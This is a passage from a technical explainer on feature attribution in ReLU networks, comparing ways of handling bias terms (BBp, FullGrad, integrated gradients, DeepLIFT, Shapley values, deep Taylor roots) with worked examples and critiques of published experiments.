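Options 2 and 3 drop the idea of compensation and base the fractions on what each input contributes to the gradient term. One argument for this is that the inputs that drive a unit also determine whether it passes on its bias. A simple rule of this kind would divide each bias in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions, which can't cancel. In the small network, the features would receive offset shares of −0.67 and −0.33, for final scores of 5.33 and 0.67.

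Option 1 gives a very different result at (2, 1):

| Unit | From its own bias | Received from the output | Total β | Fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −1 | none | −1 | A: 73%, B: 27% |
| A | −2 | −0.73 | −2.73 | x₁: 73%, x₂: 27% |
| B | +2 | −0.27 | 1.73 | x₁: 5%, x₂: 95% |

The offset shares are −1.91 for x₁ and 0.91 for x₂. Adding these to the gradient × input scores of 6 and 1 gives 4.09 and 1.91. Most of the change comes from unit B, where option 1 gives x₂ 95% of the amount because x₂ made the negative contribution. Proportional sharing gave x₂ a negative part of the same bias.

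The fractions always lie between 0 and 1, so BBp's scores can't grow without bound as those from the LRP rules do. Moving from (2, 1.9) to (2, 2.1) changes the proportional scores by about 70, but the scores under option 1 change only from (4.48, 2.42) to (4.61, 2.49).

The formula can't divide a unit's share of the offset when every input to the unit is zero, because there is nothing to take the softmax over. This happens in the small network at (0, 0), where unit B is on and is assigned the whole offset of +1, but both of its contributions are zero. It would also happen in the first layer of an image classifier when a unit's inputs are all black pixels, if black has the value 0. An implementation needs a fallback, such as dividing the share equally among the inputs.

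The compensation argument also has two weaknesses. Training fixes the bias parameters before the network receives the input being explained, so a bias can't be a response to that input's contributions. At best, it compensates for contributions typical of the training data. The formula also uses the sign of the unit's own bias, although the amount to be divided includes shares from later layers and may have the opposite sign. For example, if the output's bias in the small network rises by 10, unit A ends up with β = +0.42. Option 1 still assigns most of this to x₁, the largest positive contributor, because unit A's own bias is negative. The compensation argument implies that a positive amount should go mostly to the smallest contribution.

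The scores also depend heavily on the temperature. A very high temperature splits every amount equally among the contributing inputs, which gives scores of 5.5 and 0.5 for the small network. A temperature close to zero gives each amount to a single input, and the scores become 3 and 3. So x₁ can look eleven times as important as x₂ or equally important, depending on a setting that isn't part of the network.

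### What the bias maps show

Wang and colleagues plotted BBp's shares of the offset as bias maps for photographs from ImageNet and STL-10, and compared them with gradient maps. For a photograph of a brambling, the bias maps were stronger than the gradient map on the bird's head and wings. For a fireguard, the bias maps highlighted both the fire and the guard, while the gradient map highlighted only the guard. For a folding chair, the bias maps showed the parts of the chair more clearly than the gradient map, which included some of the wall behind it.

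They also found that on ImageNet, between 55% and 59% of the top 10% of pixels in the bias maps, depending on the option, were not among those that the gradient map picked out. On STL-10, the range was 44% to 51%. Wang (2021), in *Robust Submodular Partitioning and Linear Models of Deep ReLU Networks*, a dissertation with a chapter on BBp, describes the explanations as complementary to those from gradients. The overlap figures support this only weakly. If the gradient map's set was also its top 10%, a map of random noise would differ from it on about 90% of these pixels, so the bias maps share far more with the gradient map than chance would produce.

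In another experiment, Wang and colleagues set the biases in the early layers of an ImageNet classifier to zero when running BBp. The maps that used all the layers tended to show the most complete shapes. Without the early layers, option 1 concentrated on parts of the object, such as a dog's head, while options 2 and 3 followed contours. They conclude that biases in the lower layers make the maps noisier and that those in deeper layers reveal higher-level features. That may be right, but under option 1 the experiment could also have changed how the later biases were divided. If the zeros entered the scoring formula, every sᵢ←ⱼ in the early layers became zero, so those layers passed on the later biases in equal shares.

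Attractive maps are weak evidence. A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper, which also makes maps from bias parameters, pointed out that good-looking maps can be insensitive to the class they are supposed to explain (NeurIPS, 2019). The reviewer suggested a digit-flipping test, which Wang and colleagues ran for BBp.

The test uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It takes an image of one digit, such as an 8, and computes one attribution for the class "8" and another for a target class, such as "3". It then masks the pixels that favour 8 over 3 and measures how far the network's preference has shifted:

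(f₈(x) − f₃(x)) − (f₈(x̂) − f₃(x̂))

where x̂ is the masked image. A large value means that the attribution found pixels that really separate the two classes for this network. All three options of BBp were sensitive to the class, and their results were comparable to those of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, two methods that measure change from a baseline.

This is better evidence than the photographs because it involves changing the input and running the network again. But it doesn't show that the offset should be attributed to the features. BBp computes its fractions from the weights and the contributions, so even an arbitrary constant, spread in the same way, would produce a map that follows the object. On MNIST, if the black background has the value 0, option 1 gives it no share, which confines the map to the pen strokes. A useful control would replace the real bias contributions with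 random numbers, keep the fractions, and repeat the test. If the results stayed the same, they would be due mainly to the fractions rather than the offset.

### Objections to dividing at all

Any numbers that sum to the offset give a complete attribution. For the small network, −1 could be split into −0.5 and −0.5, −1 and 0, or 99 and −100, and the local linear model gives no reason to prefer one of these splits. With D features there are D − 1 free choices. Each rule above fixes these choices with an assumption about fairness that someone could reasonably reject, and the resulting attributions to x₁ range from 4.09 to 7.43, even with only two features. Even "equal shares" is ambiguous, since splitting the offset of −1 equally between the features gives attributions of 5.5 and 0.5, while splitting each bias equally inside LRP gives 5.13 and 0.88.

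Defenders can reply that every attribution method needs assumptions beyond completeness, and that leaving the offset out of the scores is also an assumption. A rule shouldn't be dismissed only because others are possible. Defenders can also choose between rules by experiment, as Park and colleagues did when they compared splitting rules on their sensor-fusion system. But a test can show only that one set of scores is more useful for some purpose, and a reader who sees 4.09 still needs to know which rule produced it.

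A constant function, f(x) = b, poses a more serious difficulty. No feature affects its output, so if irrelevant features must get zero, the scores sum to zero. If the scores must also sum to f(x), they have to equal b in total, which is impossible unless b is zero. No method can therefore satisfy both requirements for every function.

One reply is that constant functions are a special case that nobody needs explained. If at least one feature matters, a method can meet both requirements by giving the whole offset to the relevant features. Proportional sharing and option 1 both do this for f(x) = x₁ + 5, with a second feature x₂ that the function ignores. At x₁ = 0.01, they give x₁ a score of 5.01 and x₂ a score of zero, but 5 of that 5.01 comes from a constant that would be there without x₁. At x₁ = 0, both rules fail because neither feature has a nonzero contribution, so the rules can't assign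 the 5 to either one.

The same problem appears in the small network when its output bias rises by 10, which leaves the effect of each feature as it was. The scores at (2, 1) change as follows:

| Rule | Scores when the output is 6 | Scores when the output is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.13 and 0.88 | 13.88 and 2.13 |
| Proportional shares | 7.43 and −1.43 | 19.81 and −3.81 |
| BBp, option 1 | 4.09 and 1.91 | 6.71 and 9.29 |

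Under option 1, x₂ overtakes x₁ as the most important feature, although nothing about either feature has changed. One possible fix is to leave the output's own bias undivided and divide only the biases of hidden units, which the features can switch on and off. This fits the original argument better, but the scores no longer sum to the output. The other fix is to require only that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from a baseline x′. Constants cancel in that difference, and every feature of a constant function scores zero.

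Layer-by-layer division can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose two networks compute x₁ + x₂ + 1 by adding two hidden units that have no activation function. The hidden units are x₁ + 1 and x₂ in the first network, and x₁ and x₂ + 1 in the second. At (2, 1), gradient × input gives 2 and 1 for both networks, with an offset of 1. But each hidden unit has only one input with a non-zero weight, so proportional sharing and BBp give that input the unit's entire bias. The scores are then 3 and 1 for the first network and 2 and 2 for the second. Equal sharing gives the same scores if it counts only inputs with non-zero weights.

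BBp's scores also change under a rescaling that leaves the biases where they are. Doubling all the parameters inside unit A and halving its output weight turns 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) into ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), which is the same function. But the contributions inside unit A double, which makes the softmax more uneven and moves Option 1's scores from 4.09 and 1.91 to 3.68 and 2.32. The equal and proportional rules give the same scores because they depend only on ratios.

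Defenders can answer that an attribution should explain the network and not just its input-output behaviour, and that two networks may reach the same answer in different ways. This is a good reply when the networks process the features differently, but it is much less convincing here, where they differ only in where they store a constant or how they scale a unit.

Dividing the offset does have an advantage at the boundaries between linear regions. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that full-gradient-style explanations can jump when a tiny change in the input crosses a boundary, and the same is true of BBp. At (1, 3), where unit B is about to switch off, option 1 gives 2.68 and 2.32 on one side and 1.64 and 3.36 on the other. But gradient × input jumps further, from (3, 3) to (2, 6), and its total goes from 6 to 8 while the network's output stays at 5. Proportional sharing behaves worst when contributions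 cancel, but it is the smoothest at this boundary, giving 1.25 and 3.75 on both sides because unit B's relevance shrinks to zero along with its value.

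## Assigning the offset to neurons and layers

The network doesn't determine how much of each bias should go to each feature, so every rule for dividing the offset among features requires a choice. Srinivas and Fleuret avoid this choice by leaving each bias parameter's contribution with that parameter's unit. Their explanation, called full-gradients, has one entry for each feature and one for each bias parameter.

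They also have a positive reason for scoring units. A bicycle in a photograph is easy to recognise with any single pixel missing, but much harder with a whole wheel missing, so the wheel's importance can't be worked out from the importance of its pixels one at a time. A unit inside the network can respond to a whole group of pixels, so its score can stand for the group. This is a good reason to score units, but a weaker reason to score them by their biases. In the small network, unit A adds 4 to the output, while its bias contributes −2. A unit with zero bias would get a score of zero, however strongly it responded.

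### Treating bias parameters as inputs

Full-gradients rely on the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number k multiplies its output by k. In a ReLU network without bias parameters, every layer scales its output by the same factor, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x), so gradient × input is complete.

With bias parameters, this fails if only the features grow, because the biases stay the same size. It works again if the biases count as inputs too. Multiplying all the features and all the bias parameters by k multiplies every weighted sum by k, so f(kx; kb) = k·f(x; b). The same differentiation then gives Srinivas and Fleuret's formula for the output:

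f = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

In the small network, doubling the features to (4, 2) and the biases to −2, +4 and −2 gives 2·4 + 6 − 2 = 12, twice the original output. At (2, 1), the entries match those from LRP with bias neurons: 6 and 1 for the features, and −2, +2 and −1 for the biases.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers noted that counting biases as inputs was not a new idea, and credited the paper with extending it to implicit biases. For a curved activation function, the implicit bias is the constant term of the tangent line. A tanh unit at z = 2 has an implicit bias of 0.823, so it contributes 2.47 if its output weight is 3. Armenta checked on a three-layer network of sigmoid units that the contributions still add up exactly, as they must, because an implicit bias is defined as whatever remains after the linear term is subtracted. The tangent's constant changes whenever the input does, while the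 contribution of a bias parameter in a ReLU network is fixed within each linear region.

The extra entries are useful where the gradient is zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 at x = 2 but is flat there, so gradient × input gives x a score of 0. Full-gradients assign the 1 to the output's bias. Methods that use a baseline, such as integrated gradients, can credit x instead, but Srinivas and Fleuret object that the result then depends on the baseline. However, full-gradients do not show that increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

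Armenta proves that at almost every input the offset as a whole depends only on the function that the network computes nearby, but the single entries also depend on how the network is written. Suppose we change unit B's bias from +2 to +102 and the output's bias from −1 to −101. Near (2, 1) the function is exactly the same, but the bias entries are now −2, +102 and −101. The two networks differ far away, where the original unit B would have switched off, so a defender of the single entries can say that the networks deserve different explanations. Still, a large entry for a bias may only mean that another bias cancels it.

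### Why one score per feature is not enough

The theoretical argument for extra entries is Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility result, which concerns weak dependence and completeness. A map has weak dependence if, within a linear region, it depends only on that region's weights w and constant b, and not on where x lies in the region. The gradient has this property, but gradient × input does not because it changes with x. Completeness has the looser sense described earlier, in which some function φ recovers the output: φ(S(x), x) = f(x). A NeurIPS reviewer objected that choosing φ = f would make any map complete, but the published definition rules this out by requiring the same φ to work for every network.

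If the scores must literally add up to the output, they cannot also satisfy weak dependence in a region where w is nonzero. Weak dependence makes the scores constant within a region, so their sum is constant too, but the output w·x + b varies unless w is zero. In the small network, the output is 6 at (2, 1) and 6.3 at (2.1, 1), and no fixed pair of scores adds up to both.

That proof never uses b, so it also applies to a network with no offset. A fairer version lets each score be a fixed number sᵢ times the feature's value, as in gradient × input. Then Σ sᵢxᵢ = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b has to hold throughout the region. Differentiating gives sᵢ = wᵢ for every feature, so the equation can be satisfied if and only if b = 0.

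The general proof allows any φ. Its argument is that w and b contain D + 1 numbers while the map has only D, so two different local models must produce the same map. φ would then have to return both w·x + b and w′·x + b′ from that map at every x in the region, which is possible only if the two models are equal.

The counting step is wrong because a single real number can store two others. For example, interleaving the digits of 3.14 and 2.72 gives 32.1742, from which both numbers can be recovered. (Extra digits can record the signs.) A map could store w₁ and b in its first score and w₂ to w_D in the others. It would depend only on the local model, and one fixed φ could decode it and compute the output for any network. So the result needs a further assumption, and continuity is enough. If the scores vary continuously with w and b, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that two different local models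 have the same map, and the rest of the proof holds.

The digit trick is useless as an explanation because nobody could read the coded score as the importance of a feature. For example, raising b from 2.99 to 3.00 moves the score from 32.1949 to 33.1040. We can reasonably assume that any map people are meant to read is continuous, so the conclusion still holds for practical purposes.

Srinivas and Fleuret note that the obstacle disappears in a ReLU network without bias parameters, where the gradient has both properties. It also disappears when completeness is defined relative to a baseline in the same region as the input, because b cancels. In every other case, the theorem justifies only one extra entry, for the offset, so the argument about groups of pixels has to justify a separate entry for every bias.

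How much the result matters also depends on whether weak dependence is desirable. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example where the output is 3x₁ + x₂ throughout a region, yet integrated gradients ranks x₁ above x₂ at (4, 4) and below it at (1.5, 1.5). That looks wrong if the scores are supposed to show what the output is sensitive to. But weak dependence also causes the jumps between regions, and a NeurIPS reviewer objected to these and doubted that the property is worth having. In the small network at (1, 3), the entry for unit B's bias drops from +2 to 0 as the unit switches off. Just before the switch, unit B outputs almost nothing, but full-gradients still assign +2 to its bias and nearly −2 to what the features contribute through it.

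A similar conflict arises without counting dimensions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* reports that simple local versions of the rule that irrelevant features get zero lead to contradictions. For example, small changes in x have no effect on the flat function above at x = 2, so a local rule gives x a score of zero, but completeness relative to a baseline of 0 requires a score of 1. Completeness may also be less useful than it seems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, users of complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as finding spurious features.

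### From full-gradients to an image map

Full-gradients have too many entries for a person to read. In an image classifier, a convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of values called a channel. The same bias parameter acts at every position in its channel, but full-gradients have a separate entry for each position. A layer with 64 channels of 224 × 224 positions has 3.2 million such entries. A NeurIPS reviewer remarked that a list of every neuron's activation could also count as an explanation, and wasn't sure how useful full-gradients would be on their own.

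Srinivas and Fleuret therefore combine the entries into a single heat map, which they call FullGrad:

S(x) = ψ(∇f(x) ⊙ x) + Σ ψ(bias map of channel c)

The sum runs over all channels of all convolutional layers, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A channel's bias map holds, for each position, the bias times the derivative of the output with respect to the weighted sum at that position. The post-processing function ψ has three steps:

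1. Take absolute values.
2. Rescale the map linearly so that its values run from 0 to 1.
3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by interpolation.

This works because each position in a convolutional layer depends on a patch of the image around it, so a bias map can be overlaid on the image. A unit in a fully connected layer depends on the whole image and has no position, so FullGrad leaves its bias out. The small network therefore has full-gradients but no FullGrad map. According to the documentation for the reference code, Idiap's *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps*, the decomposition applies to any ReLU network, but the map applies only to convolutional ones.

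Each step of ψ breaks the exact sum. Taking absolute values turns the small network's entries into 6, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 12 instead of 6. Rescaling removes the output's units, and enlarging a 14 × 14 map to 224 × 224 counts each value about 256 times. Srinivas and Fleuret state that FullGrad is approximate, and Wang and colleagues repeat this in their survey. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, presents FullGrad as exactly complete, with a formula that adds the biases' total contribution to every feature's score. For the small network, this formula would give 6 − 1 = 5 and 1 − 1 = 0, which add up to 5 instead of 6.

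Keeping the signs would cause a different problem, which a NeurIPS reviewer illustrated with y = 10 − ReLU(b − x), where increasing x raises y and increasing b lowers it. With b = 5 and x = 2, the output is 7, x contributes +2 and b contributes −5. Adding both at the position of x gives −3, which makes x appear to lower y. Absolute values avoid this, but then the map doesn't show whether evidence is for or against a class.

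Because of rescaling, the size of a bias has no effect on FullGrad as the formula is written, unless the bias is exactly zero. A channel's bias is the same number at every position, so it multiplies the whole bias map, and rescaling divides it out again. For example, if the derivatives at four positions are 0, 1, 2 and 4, a bias of 0.001 and a bias of 10 both lead to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The map therefore shows where the output is sensitive to each channel, but almost nothing about how much the biases contributed. An implementation that rescales a whole layer at once would keep the relative sizes of the biases within that layer.

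### Tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad on images from the ImageNet validation set, using a VGG-16 (a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights) with batch normalisation. They blacked out the pixels that each method's map ranked lowest, up to a tenth of the image, and measured the relative change in the score of the most confident class. They chose the lowest-ranked pixels because the usual test, which blacks out the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the output falls, creates sharp edges that disrupt the network's output, and several methods did no better than random removal on it. If a map is good, removing its lowest-ranked pixels should change the score little. The change was smallest for FullGrad, ahead of the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM (which makes a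 coarse map from the last convolutional layer).

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why removing low-ranked pixels wouldn't also create edges. It probably does, to a degree that depends on the map. A smooth map tends to remove connected areas of background, while a scattered map removes isolated pixels and leaves speckles. Part of FullGrad's advantage over the gradient may therefore come from its smoothness.

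The remove-and-retrain test reduces this problem. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new classifier has seen blacked-out pixels during training, so they should confuse it less, and a large drop in accuracy suggests that the map found informative pixels. In three runs with a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, FullGrad lowered accuracy more than the gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and a variant of SmoothGrad. The test is still imperfect because, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge, the new classifier can learn from the positions of the missing pixels or from cues that the original network ignored.

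They also found that the best post-processing depends on the test. On MNIST, they compared a version of FullGrad that takes absolute values with one that keeps the signs. Srinivas and Fleuret report these averages for the digit-flipping test, which tries to turn an 8 into a 3, and for blacking out the lowest-ranked 70% of pixels:

| Map | Digit flipping (higher is better) | Pixel removal (lower is better) |
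|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.004 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.08 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.34 |

Keeping the signs moved FullGrad from last to first among the real methods in digit flipping, but made it much worse at pixel removal. Its narrow lead over the plain gradient in digit flipping means little, because the results varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 18 to 21. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to choose ψ according to the metric that matters for their application. That is sensible, but they also describe their own ψ as suited to the two tests they ran on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which weakens those results as evidence for the method.

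### Whether the biases explain FullGrad's success

Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues argued in a 2021 workshop paper, *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, that FullGrad works well for a reason unrelated to biases. In a VGG-16 without normalisation layers, the class score for a photograph of a gazelle was 23.7, of which gradient × input accounted for 15.7. The biases of the first twelve convolutional layers contributed only 0.3 in total. The last convolutional layer's biases contributed 4.0, but their map wasn't focused on the gazelle. Another 3.6 came from the fully connected layers, which FullGrad leaves out.

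Biases supply about a third of the class score for this image, so the conclusion by Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues that biases add very little is too strong here. But twelve of the thirteen layers that FullGrad uses have almost no bias contribution, and rescaling gives their maps as much weight as if the contribution were large. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues propose instead that FullGrad benefits from combining fine detail from the early layers with larger shapes from the later ones.

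DeepMaps, a method they built on this idea, multiplies each layer's activations by their gradients, adds up the channels, applies ψ once per layer and sums the results. It does not use biases as scores. They compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images by removing the highest-ranked pixels until the VGG-16 changed its decision. With DeepMaps, the decision changed after about 10% of the image was removed, compared with 12 to 14% for FullGrad and Grad-CAM and about 20% for random removal. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, DeepMaps again had the best result, with about 60% of the image removed before the decision changed.

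This shows that a map without bias contributions can beat FullGrad on that network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the biases, because DeepMaps also weights the layers differently. FullGrad applies ψ to every channel, so later layers, which usually have more channels and lower resolution, dominate the sum. The comparison also used a network where biases matter unusually little. When Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues set the biases of 26 ImageNet classifiers to zero, those with batch normalisation fell to almost zero accuracy, while all but one of the others lost at most 1%. Srinivas and Fleuret's ImageNet test used a network with batch normalisation. On ResNet-50, which also has it, DeepMaps was only slightly better than FullGrad at finding important pixels and about equal at finding unimportant ones.

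Later variants of FullGrad rely less on biases. Idiap's code includes Simple FullGrad, which combines the layers' gradient maps and omits the biases. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on vision transformers, describes FullGrad+, which keeps the bias maps but adds a gradient × input map for each layer's input. Without post-processing, the small network's FullGrad+ scores would be 6 and 1 for the features, 4 and 3 for the hidden units, and −1 for the biases combined. They add up to 13, more than twice the output, because FullGrad+ counts the features' contribution through the hidden units once at each layer.

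## Measuring change from a reference input

Full-gradients keep the offset and give it separate scores. Other methods explain only the difference f(x) − f(x′) between the outputs at the input x and a baseline x′. Their scores must add up to this difference, in which constants shared by both outputs cancel.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends this choice on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence. The usual reading of a linear model also relies on a baseline. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the same researchers on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, explains that the weights times the feature values add up to the prediction minus the intercept, with "an input with no features" as the implicit baseline. The intercept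 is the model's prediction at zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* holds that every additive attribution method needs a reference, whether or not its users state one.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

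Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores for all the features sum to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the output along the line. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. *Axiomatic Attribution* found that 20 to 300 points are enough to approximate the integral within 5%, and recommends checking the sum of the scores against f(x) − f(x′).

For the small network with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (2α, α). Unit B is on throughout, and unit A switches on at α = 1/3. The gradient is therefore (1, −1) for the first third of the line and (3, 1) for the rest, so its average is (2.33, 0.33). The scores are 4.67 for x₁ and 0.33 for x₂, which add up to 5.

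Integrated gradients assigns 5 of the output of 6 to the features, leaving f(0, 0) = 1 unassigned. This remainder is 2 higher than the local offset of −1 because unit A's bias contributes −2 at (2, 1) but nothing at the baseline. Integrated gradients includes this −2 in the features' attributions. Compared with gradient × input, the attribution to x₁ is 1.33 lower and the attribution to x₂ is 0.67 lower, in proportion to their contributions to unit A.

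The same holds for any ReLU network with a zero baseline. If b(x) is the local offset at x, then f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + b(x) and f(0) = b(0), so

f(x) − f(0) = ∇f(x)·x + [b(x) − b(0)]

The features receive only the change in the offset. Without bias parameters, the offset doesn't change and the scores equal gradient × input. Dividing only the change fits the best argument for dividing the offset, that features switch biases on and off, and it avoids crediting features with a constant that would be there without them. The explanation still needs to include f(0) if readers will compare the scores with the output.

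The method makes the biggest difference when the output has levelled off. The blog post describes a photograph that an image classifier labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, while the gradient × input scores added up to only 0.000046, so almost the entire output was offset. When the researchers scaled the image's brightness up from black, the score rose steeply at first and flattened once the brightness passed a fifth of its original value. Integrated gradients includes the gradients from the steep part, and its map highlights the boat and its spout of water, whereas the gradient map highlighted pixels below a bridge. Because the score was a probability, some of the flattening probably came from the final softmax, and explaining the logit instead might have reduced the problem.

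### DeepLIFT and Shapley values

DeepLIFT makes the same comparison inside the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) run the network on a baseline, which they call the reference, record every unit's activation, and pass back differences from those values. For a weighted sum y = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the bias b cancels, leaving Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. For an activation function, their Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives the slope of the line between two points on the curve instead of the slope of the tangent.

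In the small network, unit A's weighted sum goes from −1 at (0, 0) to 2 at (2, 1), while its output goes from 0 to 2, a slope of 2/3. Unit B's slope is 1. The score for x₁ is 2·(2·2/3 + 1) = 4.67 and the score for x₂ is 1·(2·2/3 − 1) = 0.33. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. The two methods always agree on a network like this one, with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, but can differ on deeper ones.

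Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate DeepLIFT's advantage over gradients with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10. Just above x = 10, the output is almost zero, but gradient × input suddenly assigns a little over 10 to x and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT gives x only the tiny output, so its score grows smoothly. They write that DeepLIFT never assigns importance to bias terms. Biases do get no score, but they still affect the scores of the features. At x = 11, for example, x gets 1 instead of 11 because of the bias.

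Where a network stores its biases can matter as well. *Axiomatic Attribution* gives two networks with the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function and differ only in where they subtract 1. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole.

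Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by replacing the baseline's feature values with the input's one at a time and averaging each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. In the small network, changing x₁ first takes the output from 1 to 5 and then to 6, while changing x₂ first takes it from 1 to 0 and then to 6. So x₁ adds 4 or 6, for an average of 5, and x₂ adds 1 or −1, for an average of 0. The total is 5 again, but the split differs from that of integrated gradients, because subtracting f(x′) only removes a shared constant and does not determine how to divide the rest.

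SHAP, a widely used version of the idea, measures change from an average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) defines a "base value", the expected output when no features are known, and the scores account for the difference between this value and the actual output. If the background data consist of (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the small network outputs 1 and 3, the base value is 2. If SHAP also treats the features as independent, x₁ scores 4 and x₂ scores 0. The explanation includes the base value, so its terms add up to the actual output, 6. Adding a constant to the model changes only the base value.

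Shapley values are appealing largely because they are provably the only scores with certain desirable properties. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers apply them to models in several ways that give very different results, and that some of these ways credit features the model never uses. They recommend a version with a single explicit baseline, as in the calculation that gave (5, 0). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they prove four new uniqueness results. These theorems assume a given baseline, so they don't help anyone choose one.

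### Root points as a way of dividing the offset

If the baseline's output is zero, none of the network's output is left unassigned. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) use this in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, where they take the Taylor expansion at a root point, a reference input x̃ with f(x̃) = 0. For a photograph of a building, their ideal root is the same photograph with the building blurred. It is as close as possible to the original but lacks what the network detected.

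In a ReLU network, suppose that the root lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is w and the offset is b. The expansion is then exact, and the score of feature i is

wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ − wᵢx̃ᵢ

The first term, wᵢxᵢ, is gradient × input. The second terms, −wᵢx̃ᵢ, add up to b because x̃ is a root, so Σ wᵢx̃ᵢ + b = 0. Choosing a root therefore divides b among the features. Conversely, any shares sᵢ that add up to b correspond to the point x̃ᵢ = −sᵢ/wᵢ, as long as features with zero weight get no share. Park and colleagues list the choice of root and the redistribution of the bias as separate design decisions in deep Taylor decomposition, but inside a linear region, choosing the root also determines how the bias is redistributed.

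Here are two roots for the small network at (2, 1):

| Root | Shares of the offset | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 1.6) | 0.6 and −1.6 | 6.6 and −0.6 |
| (−0.1, 1.3) | 0.3 and −1.3 | 6.3 and −0.3 |

Both are true roots in the right region, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either one. But the region's roots all lie on the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 1 with x₁ between −0.25 and 0, so the score of x₁ has to be between 6 and 6.75. Splitting the offset of −1 equally between the features, which gives x₁ a score of 5.5, would require a root at (0.17, 0.5), but unit A is off there and the network's output is 0.67 instead of zero. The scores of 4.09, 5.13 and 7.43 from the rules compared earlier also fall outside the range.

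A root may not exist. If the small network's output bias rises by 10, its output never falls below 9. Even when roots exist, searching for the nearest one in a large network is slow and may fail. Montavon and colleagues tried it on a small network that detected a handwritten digit next to a distracting one, and accepted any point where the output was below a tenth of its original value. The scores still summed to much less than the original output. Most of that shortfall must be approximation error, because the output at the accepted point was so small.

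They therefore apply the expansion to one unit at a time, where roots are easy to calculate, and each way of choosing a root gives a propagation rule. The w²-rule uses the nearest root. For unit A at (2, 1), this is (1, 0), so each feature gets 1 of the unit's value of 2. The z⁺-rule moves only the inputs with positive weights, scaling them down until the unit's value reaches zero. For unit A, the root is (0.67, 0.33), and the features get 1.33 and 0.67. The w²-rule assigns all of unit A's bias of −1 to x₁, while the z⁺-rule assigns two thirds of it to x₁ and one third to x₂.

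The z⁺-rule can fail if a bias is positive. Because of its bias of +2, unit B still has a value of 1 when x₁ reaches zero, so it has no root on that path. Montavon and colleagues avoid this by requiring biases to be zero or negative, which also makes the origin a root of their one-layer network.

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) object that the origin still isn't a valid root. A unit with a bias of −1 outputs zero at the origin, but its gradient is also zero there, so the origin is in a different linear region from every input that turns the unit on. They prove that the root must be in the same linear region as the input even when the method works layer by layer, and they find no principled way to choose among the permitted roots.

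The explanations the method can then justify depend on whether the roots move with the input. If each layer's root stays fixed for small changes in the input, Sixt and Landgraf prove that the scores reduce to the gradient times (x − x̃), which is gradient × input measured from a different origin. If the roots move, their derivatives enter the scores of the earlier layers. The theory places almost no limits on those derivatives, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

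They also checked whether the standard rules pick permitted roots. For 1,000 random inputs to a randomly initialised three-layer network, they compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Every rule they tested picked some roots with a different gradient, and for one rule only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for a root to be in the same region as the input, so the share of permitted roots may be lower. The network was untrained, so the percentages are a poor guide to real models, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that the rules follow from Taylor's theorem. The rules may still produce useful heat maps.

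### The input-shift test

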